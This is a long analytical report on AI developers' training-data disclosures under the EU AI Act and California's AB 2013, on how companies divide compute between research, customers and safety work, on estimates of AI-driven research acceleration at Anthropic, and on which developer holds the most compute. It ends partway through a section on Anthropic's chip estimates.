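These are the bands the five companies chose. The entries for Google, Meta and xAI come from Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, and the others come from the companies' own summaries.

| Model | Text | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | Top | Top | Top | Middle |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Top | Top | Top | Top |
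| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | Top | Top | None | None |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro family | Top | Top | Top | Top |
| Meta Muse Spark | Top | Top | Top | Top |
| xAI Grok 4.5 | Top | Top | Top | Top |

The form's top text band, "over 10 trillion" tokens, covers very different amounts of data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported about 15 trillion tokens of text and images for its model Kimi K2.5, and Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion. Both companies would tick the top band, as Meta would have for Llama 3.1. Since the band has no upper limit, a company could train on ten times as much text as its nearest competitor and give the same answer.

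The top band also includes very small models, such as Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, which has 3 billion parameters. If SmolLM3 was trained on just over 10 trillion tokens, its training compute was about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard formula, roughly a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

The bands are also too wide to show growth reliably. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) covers a model released in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one released nine months later. Only the size answer for video changed, moving from the middle band to the top one. That could mean an increase from 990,000 hours to just over a million, or a hundredfold increase from a much smaller amount.

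Companies can choose to give a more exact figure. In the 11 entries that Maynard compared, only Bria, which makes image generators, did so. It reported "up to 19.2 billion tokens" and 479 million images.

### What the companies wrote about their sources

The answers about sources are somewhat more informative. One real difference in the table above is that Anthropic reports no audio or video for Claude Opus 5. Meta, OpenAI and xAI used every kind of source the form lists, according to Maynard, whereas the makers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, used only public datasets. Google left three of the six source questions blank.

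The large developers are vaguest about which websites they crawled. The form calls for domain names such as example.com, but OpenAI lists kinds of site, including patent repositories, legal resources and document-sharing services. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Opus 5, also describes kinds of site, including "Top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net", which cover much of the internet. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) mentions the educational, government, legal and research sectors. OpenAI names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, while Google names none.

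Some answers don't quite fit the questions. When asked whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI ticked neither yes nor no. It added a third box marked "Other", where it wrote that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. OpenAI also said that it had not trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with the model, but that it had used interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. The first of these two answers, read alone, would wrongly suggest that OpenAI used no user interactions. Perhaps OpenAI takes "the model" to mean Astra itself, which had no public users before its release.

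The question about synthetic data matters for judging competition because it is one of the few places where a company has to disclose that it trained on another company's model. The European Commission mentions distillation as one reason for asking. OpenAI reports that it generated data for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and with specialised internal and third-party models that it doesn't name. Anthropic lists only types of model, such as "large language models", plus some unreleased models of its own. These answers don't establish whether either company trained on a competitor's model.

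The dates may be the most useful part for a forecaster. OpenAI says the latest data for GPT-6 Astra is from no later than 6 August 2026, four weeks before release. Anthropic collected some of the data for Opus 5 in July 2026 and released the model on the 23rd of that month. So both companies seem to have kept adding data until shortly before release, probably in the later stages of training. Google gives Gemini 3 Pro a "knowledge cut-off" of January 2025, ten months before release, but that term may refer only to pretraining.

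The start dates are harder to interpret. OpenAI says the crawled data for GPT-5.2 starts in about 2018 and the crawled data for GPT-6 Astra starts in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The newer model's data may include pages that someone else collected, but OpenAI doesn't explain the change.

### Finding and grading the summaries

Nobody keeps an official list of the summaries, so researchers have had to search for them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a January 2026 search that covered search engines, company legal pages, technical reports and model download pages. The researchers, from Mozilla and Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, first looked for summaries from six prominent developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI) and found none.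 They eventually found four summaries, all for models from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document that resembled one.

The large companies were then still describing their data much as they had before the law. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data in the documents accompanying GPT-5 and Gemini 3, even though both models came out after the duty began.

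Blankvoort and colleagues graded each summary on 242 points. Each point earns 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it isn't, and important points carry more weight. They combine the results into two percentages. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness covers whether people can access the document and understand it well enough to act on it. Apertus scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%.

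The later score for an OpenAI model shows where the large companies lose points. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives that model's summary 68% for transparency and 48% for usefulness. The usefulness score for public datasets is 8%, mainly because OpenAI named only Common Crawl. The score for crawled data is 24%, and the summary lost marks there because it didn't list the main domains properly.

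The grades are helpful but easy to misread. A company that reports not using a type of data has little left to explain about it, so Apertus got full marks for transparency on private, crawled, user and synthetic data by reporting that it had used none. OpenAI used all four and had many more chances to lose points. The researchers also counted optional fields as if they were mandatory, so a company could meet its legal duty and still get a mediocre grade. One person scored each summary before a second checked the scores, so the lack of disagreement between them is weak evidence that other graders would agree.

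None of this excuses the missing domain lists, since the form asks for them and the companies plainly have the information.

### What changed when enforcement began

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026, and many companies published their summaries shortly before then. The European Commission says a summary must be public by the time a model goes on the market, but OpenAI dated its GPT-5.2 summary 30 July, more than seven months after releasing the model. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and dated its summary 2 July 2026. Anthropic dated its Opus 5 summary the day it released the model.

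AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, assesses 39 summaries and reports an average grade of C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. No company had named the specific websites it crawled. The researchers found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had counted 80 public training-data summaries and 46 models that still lacked one. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance had published summaries by then. Small European developers had most of the highest grades. Among the large companies' models, GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Muse Spark got C and D+, Grok 4.5 got C for both, and DeepSeek-V4 got D+ for both.

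The list of models with missing summaries includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The AI Accountability Lab calls the list preliminary, and at least one entry, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is debatable because Google names it in its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Companies may cover several models with one document if the contents would be identical, but the researchers object that Google's family includes models trained in significantly different ways. The number of missing summaries therefore depends partly on what counts as a separate model.

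Mätzler, who represents AI companies in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. He describes its approach before August as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not say which companies had received them. In December the AI Accountability Lab said the AI Office was still investigating whether companies' summaries comply.

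The investigation is unlikely to produce exact figures. The AI Office can order corrections to a badly completed form, but it won't check whether a company used a particular work. A company that truthfully ticks "over 10 trillion" has fully answered the size question. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism in October of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

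### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers make available to Californians, including those released as far back as 2022. The developer must post documentation on its website that includes a high-level summary of the datasets it used. The law lists twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
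- the number of data points, which the developer may give as a general range
- the types of data points
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data
- when the developer collected it
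- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

California's law requires companies to report the number of data points but doesn't define a unit or set size ranges. If a company trains on 10 trillion tokens in documents that average 1,000 tokens each, it could report either 10 trillion data points or 10 billion. Companies can also choose their own ranges, so two honest answers may be impossible to compare. The European form uses a poor scale, but it is the same for every company.

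xAI sued California in federal court a few days before the law took effect. It argued that its choice of datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets, and that forcing it to publish them would take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law violates its freedom of speech and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge found that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally to show that the law would expose them.

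That ruling decided only whether to block the law temporarily, so it doesn't settle how much detail California can demand. But it shows why this argument is hard for a company to make, because the company has to describe a fact fairly precisely to a court to prove that it is a valuable secret.

By July, xAI had published its European summary for Grok 4.5 and ticked the top band for every type of data. This is consistent with the lawsuit, since the European form requires much less information about licensed and private datasets than AB 2013 does. But it suggests that xAI sees little danger in disclosing a range as wide as "over 10 trillion tokens".

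### Secrecy and disclosure

The companies have a good argument for keeping some details secret. Choosing, filtering and mixing data takes many experiments, and a competitor that could read the final recipe would get the result without paying for the experiments. The European Commission accepts this and says it designed the form to protect commercially sensitive information about sources and the way companies curate their data.

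The argument is much weaker for the total number of tokens. A competitor can't work out training compute from a token count without also knowing the number of active parameters, and it can't learn from the count which documents were worth keeping. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have all published totals. They had less to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic because they had released the models for anyone to download, but competitors could still learn little from the totals about how to build the datasets.

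Companies may withhold the names of websites to avoid lawsuits as well as commercial harm. The AI Accountability Lab notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly collecting its users' comments to train Claude, and that Anthropic's summary gave no information about the domains it had collected from. A company that listed its main domains would supply evidence to anyone considering a similar lawsuit. That is an understandable reason for secrecy, but the law is meant to help rightsholders find out whether they have a claim.

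Supporters of disclosure wanted much more information than they got. The think tank Open Future had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it credits the form with covering every stage of training but complains that the AI Office settled for broad ranges. Maynard reports that a coalition of 38 creators' and rightsholders' organisations has also complained that the EU's rules don't give its members enough information to exercise their rights. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the Dublin and Mozilla researchers argue that if small developers can publish summaries, well-funded companies should certainly be able to.

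Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, support transparency but compare current policies to nutrition labels designed without enough attention to research on which disclosures work. The comparison fits the European size bands well. The bands don't help copyright holders find out whether a company used a particular book or website, or help forecasters find out how fast datasets are growing.

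Adding bands to the form for 10–20 trillion, 20–40 trillion and 40–80 trillion tokens would be an easy way to show large differences between companies without disclosing their exact totals. Maynard expects pressure for finer bands to grow as more models reach the current top band.

### Why an exact token count would mislead too

The form would be a poor way to rank developers even if it asked for exact numbers, because it counts the tokens in the dataset, not the tokens the model processes in training. If two companies trained models of the same size, one with two passes over 5 trillion tokens and the other with one pass over 10.1 trillion, they would use almost the same compute, but the first would tick the middle band and the second the top one.

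Filtering can make a better dataset look smaller. A company might collect 100 trillion tokens and keep the best 8 trillion, while a less careful competitor collects 12 trillion and keeps 11 trillion. On the form, companies report the size after filtering, so the second company would seem to have more data. The size before filtering would be no better a measure, because much of what companies collect from the web is duplicated or useless. How software splits text into tokens also affects the total, as it did for Meta's Llama models.

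Synthetic data makes the total easy to inflate. A company that has a model rewrite a trillion tokens of web pages in five styles gains 5 trillion tokens but very few new facts. The rewriting may still improve the model being trained, for example by turning a badly written page into clear questions and answers. Readers can't tell how much of the total is synthetic, because the European form adds all the sources together.

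Images, audio and video are hard to convert into tokens. OpenAI reports that its audio and video data is "represented in part through transcripts". People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or about 12,000 tokens an hour, so transcripts of a million hours of video would contain only 12 billion tokens. If the model processed one frame a second, at an assumed 250 tokens per frame, the same videos would come to 900 billion. Moonshot AI's figure of 15 trillion for Kimi K2.5 combines text and visual tokens, so it isn't directly comparable with Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens of text.

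Token counts are least informative about reinforcement learning, in which the model writes most of the text itself while attempting tasks. Suppose the company with the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model prepares a million tasks of 500 tokens each. These 500 million tokens increase a dataset of 10 trillion by 0.005%. If the model attempts each task 100 times and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it produces a trillion tokens. Generating and then training on them takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 13% of the pretraining compute.

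Anthropic includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" in its description of Opus 5's training text, but doesn't mention the model's own attempts at those prompts. A company could argue that those attempts are a constantly changing dataset, which it may leave out of the estimate.

Realistic tasks and accurate grading matter most in this kind of training. OpenAI writes that it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real office work. A few thousand such tasks might add more to a model's commercial value than another trillion tokens of web pages, but they would not visibly change the total amount of training data.

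## How companies divide their compute between research and customers

The European summaries reveal little because companies can answer in such broad terms. A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to be more exact because it must publish its accounts, and compute is a large part of an AI company's spending. Accounts rarely include information about individual models, but they can show how much a company spends on research compute (experiments, synthetic data and training runs) and how much on serving customers.

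When the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, they gave outsiders their first good look at how AI companies divide their compute between research and customers.

### From operations to dollars

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) combines the two companies' accounts with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute to find what share of research compute spending goes into final training runs. Epoch AI had already estimated this share for OpenAI in 2024 at roughly 10%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion, but one company's figure for one year might not have been typical.

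Denain and Wu started with the spending reported in the companies' listing documents, which was $141 million for MiniMax in the four quarters to September 2025 and $216 million for Z.ai in the year to June 2025. A company pays for research some months before it releases the resulting model, so they compared each company's spending with the models it released over a 12-month period that began one quarter later. That period was January to December 2025 for MiniMax and October 2024 to September 2025 for Z.ai.

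They then took the training compute of each model, including later training stages, mostly from Epoch AI's database. If a company had released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they counted the base model's training only once. To turn operations into dollars they used this formula:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The calculation uses the H800's peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, with a higher figure for the one model whose developer said it had trained with 8-bit numbers. It assumes a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

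Those ranges greatly affect the estimated cost of training. The invented model from the start of this report, which needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would cost $7.2 million to train at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, but $33.7 million at 15% and $3.00.

Denain and Wu handled this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. In each of 50,000 draws, they picked one utilisation and one price and applied them to every model, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. This choice is cautious because if each model had its own random price, the high and low guesses would partly cancel and the final range would look too narrow.

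| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

So at all three companies, most spending on research compute went to work other than the final training runs. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3 excludes such work. If DeepSeek divided its spending as these companies did, a final run at that price would imply total research compute spending of about $25 million to $58 million.

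The shares would be different if measured in operations instead of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Jobs fail, and chips sit idle while researchers decide what to try next. If OpenAI's final runs reached 35% utilisation and everything else 15%, the final runs would account for about 20% of its research operations, twice their share of the spending. These utilisation figures are illustrative, but the final runs' share is fairly certain to be higher in operations than in spending.

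### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders, so they should be able to skip many experiments and put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. Denain and Wu checked whether the three shares fit this prediction. MiniMax's share fits, at more than twice OpenAI's. Z.ai was also behind the frontier, but its share is only slightly higher than OpenAI's.

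MiniMax's result also depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax disclosed too little about it for a good estimate, so Denain and Wu's estimate of its training cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. They estimate that it accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's total training compute in 2025. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%), about the same as Z.ai's. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound, because they removed the compute used to train Hailuo but could not remove the compute used for the research behind it.

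The accounts also have gaps. Z.ai's figure covers the fees it paid to outside suppliers of compute but not research on hardware it owned or leased, so its true research spending was somewhat higher and its share for final runs lower. For MiniMax, a separate Epoch AI dataset gives research compute of $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025. That is consistent with $141 million for those quarters plus the last quarter of 2024 only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in that earlier quarter. If the shorter period is correct, a full year's spending would be larger and the 22.6% too high.

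The cost of reinforcement learning is a smaller source of uncertainty. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoint of the appendix range is about a third of the main text's, so using it would roughly triple the estimated cost of the same reinforcement learning.

With errors this large, data from three companies can't settle the question, and Denain and Wu don't claim that they do. The share may also be the wrong measure. Outside its final runs, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute, while MiniMax spent about $109 million, roughly a fortieth as much. A follower could spend far less than the leader on experiments and still show the same percentage if its final runs were proportionally smaller.

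### Research against customers

The same Epoch AI dataset compares research compute with inference compute, which runs finished models for customers. The figures for the Chinese companies come from the listing documents, and those for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections near the end of 2025. Epoch AI treated the reported $4.1 billion for training models as all of Anthropic's research compute, and calculated inference compute from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue.

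| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

The shares in the last column depend partly on how many customers a company has, so they don't rank companies by ambition. Z.ai devoted nearly all its compute to research mainly because it had few customers to serve, with revenue of $27 million in that half-year. Anthropic devoted a smaller share to research but still spent far more on it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute that year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

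Anthropic disclosed its own figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a public sale of shares. The filing, dated 26 October, put compute and infrastructure expense at $8.945 billion for the six months to 30 June, against revenue of $16.286 billion, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of this expense went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving Claude customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

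In dollars, that means more than $4.5 billion for research and less than $3.0 billion for customers. The two may not add up to the total, because some compute fits neither category well. American accounts normally put the cost of serving paying customers under cost of revenue and the cost of developing products under research and development. But a company may count the cost of serving free users as marketing, for instance, and its engineers may use Claude to write the software that customers run on. The same chips can also serve customers during the day and run experiments at night, so the company needs a rule for splitting their cost.

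Inference cost 60% of revenue in the 2025 figures, but less than 19% in the first half of 2026. Higher prices and more efficient software could explain much of the drop. Part of it may only be a difference in accounting, because the 2025 percentage comes from a projection leaked to journalists and the 2026 one from a formal filing. I would not treat the drop as a measure of how fast inference became cheaper.

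Anthropic also had a reason to book compute as research, because doing so makes the business of selling Claude look more profitable, which helps a company that is selling shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $56 billion to $63 billion. Its cover carries the standard warning that no regulator has ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus. But investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so these figures are more trustworthy than those in a blog post or a leak.

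The split may already be out of date. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than in the first half of the year.

### Anthropic's one-week snapshot

Accounts divide compute by who benefits from it commercially, but people worried about the pace of AI development want it divided between work that makes models more capable and work that makes them safer. Anthropic published figures of this latter kind in September 2026, along with measurements of how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its AI agents. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the release came days after Amodei had called on leading developers to slow down together. Anthropic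 said it included compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, so a slowdown agreement could rely on it.

The compute snapshot covers one week. It gives AI-led research a 12% share and safety work a 6% share.

A single week may not represent how a company usually divides its compute, because large training runs start and stop. If a company used a fifth of its chips for a ten-week final training run, a snapshot taken during the run would show 20% of compute going to it, one taken afterwards would show none, and the average over the year would be about 4%. Anthropic also said it would expect its numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down, so its snapshot is more useful as a baseline for later comparisons than as a description of its normal compute use.

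The 6% can be compared with another company's figure only if both use the same denominator and the same definition of safety work. If research takes two thirds of a company's compute, 6% of all its compute is 9% of its research compute. A lot of research is also hard to classify. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that part midway through METR's work, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers therefore have only Anthropic's word for the 6% figure, though the change doesn't suggest that the figure was wrong.

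### Logged and audited reports

Several people want reports like this to become regular and verifiable because some plans for slowing AI depend on them. For example, the think tank IFP proposes that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, companies should have incentives to move compute and staff from that research to uses such as serving customers and building applications. Someone would then have to check that the compute had moved.

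*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how that could work. Each company would keep a database of every job that runs on its chips, listing its GPU-hours, chip type, time and the person responsible. For a research job, the entry would also include the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs it started. For a job that runs a finished model, the entry would include the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds back into training. The company would also keep the transcript unless the customer's contract forbids it.

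The company would next convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs with a mixture of AI and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen draw the main line between capabilities work and everything else. Any job that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Their example of a company that isn't slowing down looks like this:

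| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 2% shows why the log has to record where outputs go, since a company could otherwise produce training data and label it customer service. Dean and Larsen add the 2% to the capabilities total, bringing it to 66%. In their example of a company that is slowing down, the capabilities total falls to 20% and the share for serving customers rises to 51%.

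The company would publish its allocation regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. The report would include the chip conversion ratios, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of around 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute reported as outside that category were really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project, compared with 26% if the share were a hundredth. Somebody would also have to recognise the project from its description.

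Dean and Larsen think the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to get around it. The loopholes that worry them most include work done on chips outside the log and capabilities work filed under another heading. Companies could use either loophole without lying outright, since staff whose managers have a target to meet may resolve each doubtful case in whichever way helps meet it. Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

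A 6% error would be acceptable for some purposes. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities might really be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. But the error would be as large as the entire share that Anthropic reported for safety work, so auditors couldn't tell whether a company had doubled its safety research or abandoned it. The 6% is also the designers' own estimate for a proposed system, which is weaker evidence than an error rate measured in use.

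### How much of Anthropic's speedup came from compute

Knowing how much compute goes into research would also help explain why a company's progress speeds up. METR studied that question at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current increase in pace to AI assistance, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

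The doubling is uncertain. It is based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI).

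Anthropic's redactions make the 80% figure harder to assess, though readers might have disagreed about it even if they had seen the evidence. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% figure is too high because it overlooks the compute used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can speed up its experiments without growing its training runs any faster. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so if AI lets them produce ideas and code several times as fast, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute.

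He uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the company quadruples research compute in response, the labour term rises by a factor of 2.14 and the compute term by 1.87, so progress becomes four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of this increase and compute 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by that 55% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, which is how Tadepalli arrives at less than half.

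The argument depends on the company increasing compute as much as AI increases labour. That would be the best choice for a company that has a fixed number of researchers, values each unit of progress equally and can buy any amount of compute at a constant price. The last condition is doubtful, because in 2026 Anthropic could get more research compute only by competing for scarce chips or by taking them from training or customers. If each doubling of research compute also doubled the price of getting more, the company in the example would increase its compute only 1.6-fold. AI would then directly account for about 62% of the acceleration, which is between the two positions.

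Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company's spending may provide a check on that inference. Research compute was already growing before the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that good ideas become harder to find, so a company needs steadily more labour and compute just to keep up its old pace. Only growth above the old trend can therefore explain a faster pace.

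The accounts up to June 2026 show no clear sign of the increase Tadepalli expects. If research took between half and two thirds of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, research compute spending was running at an annual rate of $9 billion to $12 billion, compared with $4.1 billion in 2025. That is roughly three- to fourfold growth a year, and Anthropic's total compute spending had been growing about fourfold a year since 2023. The jump in the third quarter could be the increase Tadepalli expects, but the extra compute could also have gone to customers. Spending is only a rough measure of compute, since newer chips provide more compute per dollar. METR was in a better position to judge, because Anthropic showed it the training compute used in each area of research.

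How much compute goes to research affects estimates of how much AI is helping researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of this project, reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before, because training compute is growing no faster. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, and that experiment compute isn't growing faster either. Labour must then have risen by the square of the speedup in methods, or four- to ninefold, and she thinks the figure today may be about tenfold. But if experiment compute rose along with labour, a two- to threefold increase in each would initially have been enough. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's figure better, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

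Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, then neither the faster research nor the extra compute would have existed without AI, and it is reasonable to credit AI with both. Tadepalli credits AI only with what it would have achieved if compute had stayed on its old path. Both shares could be correct because they measure different things.

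Tadepalli concludes that governments have more reason to restrict research compute. In his model, that conclusion doesn't depend on the 44% figure. Cutting a company's research compute from 66% of its total to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would slow software progress by about 42% whatever caused the earlier acceleration. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because the AI systems that now do much of the research run on the same chips.

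## Which company has the most compute

OpenAI probably had the most compute at the end of 2025, according to estimates Epoch AI released in September 2026, but its lead over Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab) was too small to be sure. The dataset also covers Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). Outsiders have to estimate compute because none of the leading American developers publishes the number of chips it uses.

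### Owned, rented and used

Google probably owns more AI chips than any other company, but it rents some to customers, including Anthropic, and uses others for advertising and search. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore counts the chips each developer has available for research, training and serving its models, whoever owns them. The count includes a chip from when it starts running in a data centre, even if it is sometimes idle.

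The company using a data centre can change quickly, even when the owner stays the same. SpaceX built the Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee to train its own models, then rented all of it to Anthropic in May 2026. A ranking by ownership would still count those chips as SpaceX's.

Some chips are hard to assign to a single company. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. Anthropic pays for the compute used for those sales, so Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total. OpenAI didn't pay for the compute Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's total probably leaves it out. Including it could raise that total by up to about a quarter.

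Epoch AI converts different kinds of chips into H100-equivalents so that it can add them up. It divides a chip's theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10^15. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as 0.66 of an H100 and Nvidia's GB200 as 2.53.

Converting chips to H100-equivalents leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Two companies with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore serve quite different numbers of customers if one had newer chips.

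### How good the evidence is for each company

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this capacity and the power each type of chip draws, assuming that the chips added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. Its estimate for 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Dividing OpenAI's cloud spending, as given in press reports, by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million. The two methods differ more for 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

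The power figures are also ambiguous, because a data centre's power can mean the power for its computers or the total including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant the computers alone. If it meant the total, it had fewer chips.

The main evidence for Anthropic comes from its biggest competitor. In a memo for investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this powered Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than the newest Nvidia chips, and gets:

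1,377 megawatts × 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt ≈ 1.19 million

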